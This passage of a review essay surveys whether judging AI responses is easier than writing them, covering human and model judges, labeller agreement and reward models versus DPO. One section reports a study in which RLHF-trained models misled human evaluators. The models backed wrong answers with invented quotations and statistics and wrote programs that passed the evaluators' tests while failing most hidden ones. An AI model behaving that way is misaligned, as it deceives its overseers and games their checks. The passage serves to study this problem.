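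GPT 5.4 is probably not as good at catching its own wrong scores as it was at catching the ones in the test. The wrong scores in the test were right scores with a random change, whereas a wrong score that GPT 5.4 writes itself is one it already considers likely. Davidson and colleagues did not test how well a model chooses among its own answers.

Davidson and colleagues found a gap on factual questions where Song and colleagues found none. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models in the earlier study had seen the trivia facts often enough to recall them as well as they could recognize them. But the largest of those models answered only 41% of the questions correctly, so there were many facts it could not recall. The results may differ instead because Song and colleagues asked each model to judge its own answers, and a model that has just given a wrong answer from memory has only the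 same memory to check it against.

### Picking one option and checking one answer

Exams often give the right answer alongside several wrong ones. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps a model. On some questions the model saw all the options and chose one. On others it saw the options one at a time and judged whether each was right. It also answered the questions without options, and another model compared its answers with the correct ones. The questions came from the hardest level of MATH and from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with up to ten options per question.

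Qwen models of every size did far better at choosing an answer than at writing one. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters seemed to have nearly mastered both benchmarks when they could choose the answer, but models with 32 billion got only about 60% right when they had to write it. Checking options one at a time was about as hard as writing, and smaller models did worse at checking than at writing.

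However, the checks were scored strictly. A model passed a question only if it accepted the right option and rejected every wrong one. If a model judged each option correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only about 60% of ten-option questions, because 0.95 to the tenth power is about 0.60. So the result doesn't show that checking a single answer is as hard as writing one. Scoring each verdict separately would be too generous, since a model that rejected every option would score 90% on ten-option questions.

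A model can also get similar scores for checking and writing but pass different questions. Qwen 2.5 7B passed about 50% of the MATH questions by checking and about 52% by writing, but the two sets of results agreed at only 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The results from choosing and writing agreed even less, at 0.26.

A model can sometimes choose well without understanding the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a 4B model to pick the right option from the options alone, without seeing the question. It reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would give about 10%, and 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, which has two options per question. Wrong options evidently tend to differ from right ones in wording or in some other way unrelated to the question. A model that compares two responses could rely on similar clues.

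A model that can perfectly check whether an answer is right can always choose correctly between two answers, by checking each one. But a model that always chooses correctly may still be unable to check a single answer, because when choosing it can rely on one of the options being right. Shown "The capital of Australia is Sydney" beside "The capital of Australia is Banana", a model with a rough idea of geography would choose Sydney, but it would have to be able to check each answer to tell that both are wrong.

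Chandak and colleagues also show that the number of right answers affects which task is harder. If a question has only one right answer, checking can't be much harder than writing, because anyone who can produce the right answer can compare it with the one being checked. If there are many right answers, being able to produce one is little help in judging a different one, as in Wentworth's example of programs that halt.

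How hard an answer is to check depends on whether a simple rule separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Having more right answers doesn't always make checking harder. There are infinitely many odd numbers, for example, but you can recognize any of them by its last digit.

### Listing everything that would be right

Some tasks require accounting for every right answer. Teachers who write answer keys have to list the answers they will accept, and programmers who write tests have to allow for every correct program. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models were much better at judging candidates one at a time than at accounting for every right answer.

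In the simplest version, a model received 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". It either judged separately whether each word fit the rule or listed all the words that did. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if the model includes most of the right words and few wrong ones.

| Model | Judging each word | Listing the words |
|---|---|---|
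| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no reasoning | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low reasoning | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Both tasks need the same knowledge, and the model saw the same 15 words in both, but a model listing the words has to deal with all of them in one response and decide when to stop. With a checkbox to fill in for every word, Qwen 2.5 14B no longer had to decide when to stop, but it still scored only 0.53, compared with 0.76 when it judged the words one by one. Once GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 could reason before answering, they could go through the words individually, and the gap almost disappeared.

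In one case in the same experiment, writing was easier than judging. Chen and colleagues asked three of the smaller Qwen models to write a short program that applied the rule, then ran the programs on the words. The programs scored between 0.98 and 1.00, far higher than the models scored when they judged the same words directly. Even the 3B model could write code to check for a double letter, though it could not reliably judge whether a given word had one.

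The gap was large again on programming problems. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.90 when it judged whether a program was correct, but the tests it wrote from the problem descriptions accepted only 42% of the correct programs. Tests written by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 without reasoning accepted 36% and 44%. Their tests still rejected most wrong programs, so a developer who tried them only on wrong ones would think they worked well.

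The models were good at choosing which inputs to test but bad at working out what the program should return. When Chen and colleagues ran a correct program to fill in the expected results, the share of usable test sets from Qwen 2.5 14B rose from 21% to 69%, and the usable sets still caught about 95% of the wrong programs. Writing tests includes solving the problem, because the writer has to work out the correct result for each input.

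Language models often miss errors when judging, including omissions. Chen and colleagues planted errors in word lists and asked models to review them. After correcting for false alarms, they found that the models noticed about 30% of the wrong words that had been added and about 9% of the right words that were missing, though the second figure was too uncertain to rule out zero. A reviewer can examine a wrong word on the list but has to think of a missing word to notice its absence, so checking for omissions includes some of the work of writing the response.

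### Why the same model can look like a good judge or a bad one

A judge's decisions depend partly on which models wrote the answers. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) tested eight models as judges of answers to mathematics problems. The judges tended to prefer answers from whichever model was better overall, even when those answers were wrong. Simple grammatical patterns in the answers were enough to predict 70% of the judges' decisions.

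A judge like this can seem accurate without checking any answers. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and another 40%, independently. When only one of them is right, it is the stronger model 86% of the time, so a judge that always favours the stronger model's style will have 86% accuracy on those pairs. But the answers it selects are right 80% of the time overall, the same as using the stronger model alone. Judges in that study could reliably tell which model was better, but using them did not reliably improve the answers.

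Models also reject a wrong answer more easily when it is obviously wrong. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash whether a song had held a certain place in the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs, in a given week. Some of the wrong songs were picked at random from the top ten, and others had held the same place a few weeks earlier or later. The odds that a model would reject the song were about 40% lower for the second group, and songs from the weeks immediately before and after misled both models most easily. A benchmark with obvious wrong answers will therefore overstate how well a judge would do on a good model's mistakes, which are rarely obvious.

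Giving the judge the right answer removes most of the difficulty. Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, mark answers to the MATH questions. Its agreement with the true marks was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the judge was given the correct answer, agreement rose to 0.98, and a model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. Without the correct answer, judges erred mostly by accepting wrong ones. On two other benchmarks, this accounted for more than 80% of the errors made by DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini.

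A passage of text can help in a similar way. Someone judging a summary, or an answer to a question about an article, can look for the relevant sentence, while someone judging an answer to a trivia question has only their memory to rely on.

A judge without an answer key can answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference, as Lin, Wei and colleagues propose in *Do Before You Judge*. They had found that across 11 models and 21 tasks, skill at writing was only weakly related to skill at judging, mainly because judges were so easily influenced by the responses they were judging. If a judge's own answer is wrong, though, this method will lead it to reject right answers and accept responses that make the same mistake.

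*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) found that many models were also substantially better at judging whether an expression suited its context than at producing suitable expressions.

How researchers obtain a judgment also matters. Small models that judge badly when asked may still contain useful information about quality. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that judgments read directly from the internal states of small models that write poorly were accurate on several reasoning benchmarks. This may partly explain why Saunders and colleagues, who trained their models to judge, found a gap more consistently than Jiang and colleagues, who only asked theirs for judgments.

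The results for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.8 are probably the most relevant to models now in use, although their makers have released newer models since. Song and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues mostly tested models from 2023 and 2024, which did little or no reasoning before they answered. A model that reasons at length can draft, check and revise an answer before the user sees it. Its writing then already includes some judging, so a separate judge has less to add.

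Whether reasoning closes the gap depends on the task. It almost completely closed the gap for Chen and colleagues' word lists, where a model could apply the rule to each word. On the tests for computer programs, reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 a lot but didn't close the gap, and it didn't help GPT-5.1.

More reasoning helped little with facts. When Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning level from low to medium, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 recalled hardly any more of the index values, scores and lottery numbers. GPT 5.4 mini accepted more values, both right and wrong. The share of right values it accepted rose from 71% to 91%, but the share of wrong ones it rejected fell from 54% to 43%, so its average as a judge rose by only four points.

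## Can people and models tell which of two open-ended responses is better?

Unlike a Sudoku puzzle, a poem, a summary or a piece of advice has no answer key. When seven of Stiennon and colleagues' labellers split four to three over the wedding-dress summaries, they could rely only on their own opinions. Researchers can instead test how well someone judges such responses by checking whether that person agrees with other judges, with experts, or with the verdict that people reach after longer study.

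Each standard has a weakness. Judges who share a bias will agree and still be wrong. Experts may value rigour where the user wanted a quick answer. A judgment made after longer study is closest to what most people would call correct, but longer study takes too long to use on large amounts of training data.

### How often people agree

Labellers who compared responses for Saunders and colleagues agreed with one another about 75% of the time. More recent figures are similar or lower. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, compared long research reports written by AI systems, and at least three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. They agreed 71.4% of the time and were unanimous on 57.8% of the pairs, with less agreement on the arts than on law. These pairs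 were harder than most because the researchers kept only the best two reports for each question.

People agree even less about what is persuasive. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

To see what these rates say about a single label, suppose that a share q of all possible labellers would choose the same response from a pair. Two labellers agree if both choose that response or both choose the other one, so

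agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If every pair is equally hard, 75% agreement means that a single label matches the majority view about 85% of the time (q ≈ 0.85). But labellers would also agree 75% of the time if half the pairs were obvious and they guessed on the rest, in which case half the labels would contain no information. In the first case, the majority of three labellers would match the majority view 94% of the time, but collecting more labels doesn't help with pairs on which everyone is guessing.

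People agree more when the question is narrower. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) gave people a response and a specific rule and asked whether the response broke it. Two people agreed 88.9% of the time, or 0.76 after correcting for chance. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people chose the better of two replies in conversations about dementia care, and their agreement was 0.52 on a similar measure. Knowing exactly what to look for probably helped the first group more than the fact that they were verifying one response rather than comparing two.

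### Do people compare more reliably than they rate?

Developers usually collect comparisons instead of ratings because they expect people to disagree less about which response is better than about whether a response deserves a 3 or a 4. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* by having the same people label the same data both ways.

They took 720 pairs of responses from a public dataset released by Anthropic. The 33 labellers were on a graduate computer science course and had an hour of training. At one time they rated each response from 1 to 5, and at another they chose the better response in each pair or said that they had no preference. Two people labelled every pair. Dsouza and Kovatchev then worked out which response each person's ratings favoured, so that they could measure both formats in the same way:

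| Measure of agreement between two people | From separate ratings | From comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Same preference | 54% | 59% |
| Same preference, or at least one had none | 86% | 81% |
| Agreement beyond chance (0 to 1) | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Comparing did slightly better on the first measure and slightly worse on the second. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparing is easier or less ambiguous. With 720 pairs, they could have missed a small advantage but would have detected a large one.

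Labellers' ratings also often conflicted with their own comparisons. The two showed the same preference only 60% of the time, about as often as two different people's comparisons matched. Either labellers often change their minds, or rating and comparing lead them to notice different things. Dsouza and Kovatchev favour the second explanation, partly because the pairs labellers disagreed about most when rating were mostly different from the ones they disagreed about most when comparing.

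Experts can disagree widely when they rate each response separately. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts scored a model's answers from 1 to 5. The average correlation between two experts' rankings was 0.158, where 0 means the rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. Harsh or lenient marking can't explain this, because a ranking ignores how high the marks are. But in *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts scoring emotional-support replies agreed well beyond chance. Their agreement was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user and 0.69 on how far it helped the user see the problem differently. Their clinical training and having a defined quality to score probably both helped.

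### Comparing and scoring by model judges

CriticEval, a 2024 benchmark of language models as critics, found that comparing responses was the hardest of its critique tasks. Studies of newer models mostly find that comparing responses works better than scoring them, but also suggest that much of the advantage comes from avoiding ties.

GPT-5 could often tell which of two responses was better even when it gave them the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of responses, both by scoring each response from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. It used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 59.8% of pairs, but it declared a tie in only 3.9% when it compared them directly. Counting a tie as half right, GPT-5 picked the response with the higher reference score 60.5% of the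 time by scoring and 80.6% of the time by comparing. In pairs where it gave both responses the same score but the reference scores differed, its direct comparisons were right 78.5% of the time.

Five hundred of these pairs were very easy because each contained a normal response and a deliberately unhelpful one. Landesberg also warns that the advantage did not always appear when the judge had to choose from four responses.

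A judge's overall correlation with reference scores can also overstate how well it compares responses to the same prompt. In Landesberg's larger test, with 5,000 prompts and four responses to each, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from recognizing which prompts get better responses. Picking the response that GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement over a random pick that a perfect judge would have.

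In other studies the advantage of comparing was smaller. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) reports a gain of between zero and about four percentage points when GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash predicted how particular people had rated items in the iNews dataset. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) found that, on personal advice, comparisons matched the majority of human judges 73% of the time, while separate scores matched it 63% to 69% of the time. Two model judges also agreed with each other more often when they compared responses.

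*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparing academic papers worked better than scoring them, but the advantage disappeared once the scores were recalibrated. The scores had ranked the papers about as well as the comparisons had, but they were in the wrong place on the scale. That would matter to someone who accepts every paper above a fixed mark, but not to someone choosing between two responses, unless the scores were tied.

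### Comparing can exaggerate small differences

A judge that almost never declares a tie will pick a winner even when two responses are equally good. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four open models pairs of responses that followed their instructions equally well. The models gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairs when comparing them directly, even though a tie was an option.

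Tripathi and colleagues then tested whether style could change a judge's verdict. They recorded which of two responses the judge preferred and had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, more complicated or more flattering, without changing its facts. The judge switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when it compared the two, and in about 9% when it scored them separately.

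Coarse scores hide small differences, whether or not they matter. In Landesberg's test they hid real differences in quality, and here they hid differences in tone. But coarseness can't be the whole explanation, because separate scores still detected responses that broke their instructions. Comparisons detected these too, but became much less accurate when Tripathi and colleagues made the faulty response more assertive.

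Comparisons can also contradict one another. When Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models compare responses to the same prompt, the 8B model preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C in 10.8% of cases, and the 70B model did so in 7.6%. The Bradley-Terry rule gives each response a single score, so a reward model trained with it cannot match all three preferences in such a cycle.

Some model verdicts are close to random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare each of 29 pairs of responses 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's usual verdict for that pair, and for about a quarter of the pairs the figure was over 20%. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, and the judges scored both responses above 9 out of 10 on average, but they still usually picked a winner. If a label records only the winner,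 these pairs look as informative as pairs with an obvious difference.

### Creative writing without obvious errors

Many pairs are easy to judge because one response contains a mistake. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark that tries to remove such clues. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of creative texts, from poems and short stories to speeches and advertisements. The developers first removed responses with factual errors, bad grammar or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then scored each remaining response from 0 (fundamentally flawed) to 3 (creative enough to publish). A pair was included only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same response and the scores differed by at least one point.

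| Type of judge | Number of models | Average agreement with the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models | 4 | 52.7% |
| General language models, asked to choose | 14 | 53.9% |
| Reward models that reason before scoring | 3 | about 65% |

The 81.8% that the paper highlights for reward models that reason is one model's score on the English pairs. That model scored 73.3% on the Chinese pairs, and two others of the same kind scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. So reasoning may help a reward model, but it isn't enough by itself. It also didn't reliably help the general language models. OpenAI's o3, set to reason at length, agreed with the annotators on 48.1% of the English pairs, while Doubao 1.5 Pro, which doesn't reason first, agreed on 68.7%.

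Two details make the averages less certain. The English results for two of the four standard reward models are almost identical in every genre, which may be a copying error. Also, the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840, although the developers tried to match their lengths. A preference for longer texts should have raised the judges' scores, which makes their low scores more surprising. The same preference may have contributed to the 81.8%.

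On the 600 Chinese pairs, o3 agreed with the annotators 42% of the time. Guessing would rarely score below 46% on that many pairs, so o3 was probably not guessing. It seems to have detected real differences between the texts and chosen the ones the annotators liked less. If so, its criteria differed from theirs, and reading the texts more carefully would not fix that.

Newer models have not done much better. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested eight models as judges on a sample of the same pairs. The models agreed with the annotators 51% to 64% of the time, with GPT-5.2 at 53%. When the researchers swapped the order of the two texts, the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 11% to 79% of the pairs.

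### Whether better writers are better judges

Some of these judges also write well, so the two skills may be related. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models by how well they wrote and by how well they judged. A model ranked higher for writing if GPT-4o preferred its responses, and higher for judging if its judgments of other models' responses matched GPT-4o's.

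The two rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.97 on Arena-Hard, a set of mostly technical prompts, and 0.84 on AlpacaEval, which has more open-ended ones. But these figures exclude every pair on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the responses were swapped, which was 51% of the pairs on Arena-Hard and 58% on AlpacaEval. The correlations were much lower with those pairs included. The study therefore shows that better writers tend to be better judges on the clearer pairs.

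A model that resembles GPT-4o might also do well on both measures just because it shares GPT-4o's preferences. Liu and colleagues have a partial answer. They combined models' scores as judges with their scores on IFEval, an instruction-following test that a program can mark. The resulting ranking of 23 models correlated at 0.94 with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on people's votes.

A correlation between models' writing and judging ability doesn't show that any model judges better than it writes. The two rankings would match perfectly even if every model picked the better of its own responses less often than a coin toss would, as long as better writers chose correctly more often than worse ones. The correlation does suggest that a model that writes poorly will usually judge poorly too, and that developers who want a good judge should start with a good writer.

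### When the more convincing response is wrong

A judgment can be easy because the judge relies on something easier to see than quality. One judge that Chen, Dong and colleagues tested gave 9.26 out of 10 to a research report of about 12,000 tokens on computational chemistry, while a human expert gave it 5.87. The user had asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's direction is uncertain. The report covered simulation in general at length but spent only a few sentences on the uncertain direction.

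People make similar mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that people approve flawed responses that are assertive, flattering or wordy. The finding about assertiveness comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo. Wen and colleagues asked whether ordinary training would teach a model to exploit such weaknesses without anyone intending it to.

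They used tasks with known answers, so that they could tell when people had approved something wrong. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Wen and colleagues compared people's verdicts before and after training the models with reinforcement learning:

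| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong responses approved before training | Wrong responses approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; reward model trained on Chatbot Arena comparisons | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions; reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs; passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

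The models' responses were hardly more likely to be correct than before, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. In the second row, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. When asked what would happen if money were redirected to open-access journals, the model wrongly answered that publishers would have more funds, and supported this with invented quotations full of statistics. An evaluator agreed, citing the statistics as a reason. The trained model's programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running their own tests. The programs often passed those tests while failing others. One passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but had an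 error that was easy to find.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models did become more accurate, and their wrong responses misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

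The experiment used models with only 7 billion parameters, and evaluators judged one response at a time. Seeing a second response might have helped them, for example if it argued for the other answer, but it might also have misled them if the wrong response had the more impressive evidence. The first row still gives reason for caution about comparisons, because the reward model it covers was trained on people's choices between two responses.

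### What makes judgments more reliable

More time seems to help people a lot. The answer key for the reading questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes, and even before the model was trained they were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Time doesn't explain all of this difference, because the answer key also pooled several people's opinions. And a little extra effort was not enough to keep the people who checked the programs from making mistakes.

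For a model judge, the easiest precaution is to ask more than once and swap the order of the responses. Yagubyan found that the majority verdict needed 11 repeated comparisons, on average, to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50. Repetition averages out random errors but not consistent ones, such as always favoring the more assertive response.

Having models reason before they judge open-ended responses has had mixed results. Chen, Dong and colleagues found that reasoning raised Qwen3 32B's agreement on creative writing from 61% to 64%, but lowered its average over all their tasks from 58% to 53%.

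Written criteria helped more on some tasks. The same researchers gave their judges a list of criteria for research reports, which raised average accuracy from 55% to 71% on one set of reports and from 42% to 48% on another. Criteria hardly changed results on creative writing and made judgments of scientific surveys' content less accurate. They probably help most where people can say in advance what makes a response good.

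Writing separate criteria for every question takes experts a lot of work. Lv and colleagues instead trained a model to write them, so experts only had to choose which of two reports they preferred. They rewarded the model when its criteria gave the preferred report a higher score. On new pairs, these criteria identified the preferred report more often than general-purpose ones did.

The effect of expertise is harder to assess, because these studies did not have experts and laypeople judge the same pairs and then check both groups' judgments against a trusted verdict. Experts don't always agree with each other. The clinically trained raters agreed when they had defined qualities to score, but the 16 experts who scored managerial answers barely agreed.

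There is more direct evidence that written criticism helps people find flaws. Saunders and colleagues trained a model to point out flaws in summaries. For example, when a summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, the model pointed out that it should have mentioned that the kingdom is in a video game. People who saw such criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. When the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries, labellers who saw the model's criticisms found the planted flaw 50% more often.

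Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, even though their own summaries were harder to criticize. But this experiment counted the flaws that people found, and finding more flaws doesn't always lead to a better choice between two responses. If a model criticizes only one response, or if one response's flaws are easier to describe, the labeller may reject the better one. Saunders and colleagues also found no clear evidence that larger models had a smaller gap between detecting that a response was flawed and explaining why. A labeller who relies on such a model will therefore miss some flaws that the model could detect but could not explain.

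## Does easier judging make for easier learning?

Developers can use collected comparisons in two ways. In offline training, they fit the writing model to the pairs directly, as in DPO. In online training, they first fit a reward model to the pairs, then train the writing model on its own new responses, which the reward model scores, as in RLHF. Online training is slower and more complicated, but Swamy and colleagues note that it has repeatedly performed better in academic, industry and open-source tests. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) also reports that online DPO did significantly better than offline DPO on tasks with and without checkable answers.

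This is odd, because the reward model learns only from the comparisons, and no person judges the new responses. Training a reward model first can therefore lose information about people's preferences but can't add any. Swamy and colleagues think this extra step helps because judging is easier to learn than writing, which would mean that easier judging also makes learning easier.

### Why the extra step should make no difference

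Swamy and colleagues first prove that, under ideal conditions, both routes lead to the same model. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and people prefer A to B 75% of the time, B to C 75% of the time, and A to C 90% of the time.

The simplest offline method has no reference model and uses the log-probability of a response as its score. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, A then beats B 75% of the time if A is three times as probable as B. If B also beats C 75% of the time, the probabilities of A, B and C must be in the ratio 9 to 3 to 1, or about 69%, 23% and 8% if these are the only responses.

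An online method first trains a reward model on the same preferences, and it learns to score A about 1.1 points above B, and B about 1.1 points above C. Reinforcement learning then trains the writing model to maximize its average score plus a bonus for variety. At the optimum, each response's probability is proportional to e^score, so scores of 2.2, 1.1 and 0 again give probabilities in the ratio 9 to 3 to 1.

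The general proof has the same steps. If the reward model and the writing model can represent the same scoring functions, the best fit to the comparisons is the same function for both, so r(x, y) = log π(y|x). Reinforcement learning turns that score back into probabilities:

e^r(x, y) = e^(log π(y|x)) = π(y|x)

This holds no matter how few comparisons there are, but it assumes that training always finds the best fit. A version with a reference model also assumes that the writing model can represent the ideal solution. Because online training does better in practice, at least one of these assumptions must be false.

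### Testing the puzzle on Reddit summaries

Earlier studies had often used different algorithms for the two kinds of training, so the algorithm could have caused the difference. Swamy and colleagues used DPO for both. They worked with Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected.

For offline training, they ran DPO on the human comparisons. For online training, they first fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. The SFT model then wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the top summary paired with the bottom one. Both methods used the same settings and number of training steps, so only the pairs differed.

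Online training won by about 10 to 12 percentage points, with GPT-4o as the judge. It also improved a model already trained with offline DPO more than a second pass over the human comparisons did. Online training did better on the training objective itself too, so its advantage was not only a result of GPT-4o's preferences.

Swamy and colleagues then considered five other explanations. One is that a model learns more from its own responses than from those from other sources. They object that the labels on the model's own responses come from a reward model trained on the old data, and that nobody has explained how relabelling would help. Another is that offline training lets the model drift too far from its starting point. They accept that this contributes, but their online and offline runs used the same penalty on drift and still differed.

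A third explanation is that extra samples make the best solution easier to find, even if they contain no new information, much as a few more filled squares make a Sudoku easier. The researchers tested this by nearly tripling the number of prompts in online training, but the summaries hardly improved.

Another possible explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data. To test this, the researchers replaced the human comparisons, which covered summaries from many sources, with pairs written by the SFT model alone and labelled by GPT-4o. Online training from the SFT model then did only about as well as offline training, but it still improved the model already trained with offline DPO.

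The remaining explanation is that reward models are better at judging unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues compared a separate reward model with a DPO-trained model used as a judge, which scores a response by how much training has raised its probability. The separate reward model did better at best-of-N selection. But it was also more accurate on new comparisons of the kind seen in training, even though both judges had learned from the same data. The researchers therefore asked why the separate reward model had learned more.

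### A simple judge and a narrower search

Their own explanation builds on the statistical argument that a simple rule for judging takes fewer examples to learn than a complicated rule for writing. Large neural networks tend to learn a simple rule if one fits the data, so a reward model may learn to score summaries from fewer comparisons than it would take to learn to write them directly. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among writing models that are best according to some simple scoring rule, while offline training has to search among all possible writing models.

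Swamy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a maze. A model learning to judge routes has to learn that those reaching the exit without crossing a wall are better than others. If it instead learns to walk the maze directly from comparisons, it needs examples that show which way to turn in every square.

The equivalence proof does not rule this out. It says that any score can be turned into a writing model and back, but not that both forms are equally simple. Suppose labellers care only whether a summary of the Reddit post about cycling to the beach mentions that this is the man's first date. A judge has to check one thing. Suppose also that, in the ideal writing model, mentioning it triples a summary's probability before rescaling. To choose the first word, the writer has to know how often each opening leads to a mention:

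| Opening word | Starting probability | Chance of mentioning the first date later | Multiply by | Ideal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My" | 50% | 60% | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 = 2.2 | 61% |
| "Going" | 50% | 20% | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 = 1.4 | 39% |

The multipliers depend on what the starting model tends to write as well as on what labellers want, and the writer needs a new set for each later word. DPO has to learn all of them from the pairs, even though its loss looks like a reward model's.

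If the explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is no simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues tried to create that condition in two ways. In one, they asked for two-word summaries, which leave the writer almost nothing to plan. Online training then improved the offline model by at most about one percentage point.

In the other test they made judging harder by scoring each summary with ROUGE-L, which measures how many of its words appear in the same order in a reference summary. To apply that rule exactly, a judge has to know the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it. Online training gave no improvement. A second pass of offline training helped slightly, so the model still had room to improve.

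These results fit the hypothesis, but each test changed more than the difficulty of judging. Two-word summaries of the same post are often nearly identical, so the best and worst of 25 may hardly differ. A reward model that can't see the reference also has to predict which words the reference contains, and a bad reward model would bring no gain under any explanation that depends on a good one. In another test, a reward model much smaller than the writing model was about as good at best-of-N selection as one of the same size, which is better evidence that judging summaries is simple.

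The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage will vanish once there are enough comparisons to teach writing directly. In the experiments, the advantage stayed about the same as the number of comparisons grew. Swamy and colleagues suggest that even the full dataset, with over 90,000 comparisons, was far too small for it to vanish.

### When the reward model is worth training

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out how many comparisons a simple scoring rule might save. Suppose responses have d features but only k of them affect quality. With n comparisons, a reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to

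k log d / n

whereas the corresponding error for DPO shrinks no faster than d / n in their example. DPO loses the benefit of having few relevant features because it has to learn how each token affects everything that might follow, as in the table of opening words.

The saving may be modest in practice. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that between 4.2% and 7.5% of a reward model's features can be enough. If 200 of 4,000 features matter, k log d is about 1,660, so DPO would need roughly 2.4 times as many comparisons as the reward model, ignoring constants the formulas omit. The proof covers a task with only two tokens. It also relies on finding the best small set of features, which is impractical on large problems, and the guarantee for a faster method is weaker.

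In an experiment with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, Shi and colleagues tested separate reward models against DPO-trained ones, training each on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. The separate reward models were better judges when comparisons were scarce.

A reward model can also make the results worse. Shi and colleagues prove that if the reward model can't represent what people want but the writing model can, DPO does at least as well as RLHF and sometimes better. When they restricted the reward model by training only its last few layers, an online form of DPO beat RLHF. When they instead gave RLHF a perfect reward model and froze half of the writing model's layers, RLHF did better. So online training has an advantage only if the reward model is good enough, which the procedure doesn't guarantee.

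### Learning to judge without learning to write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) agree in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a DPO-trained model is usually a worse judge than a separate reward model trained on the same pairs. But they deny that this is because the DPO-trained model also has to learn to write.

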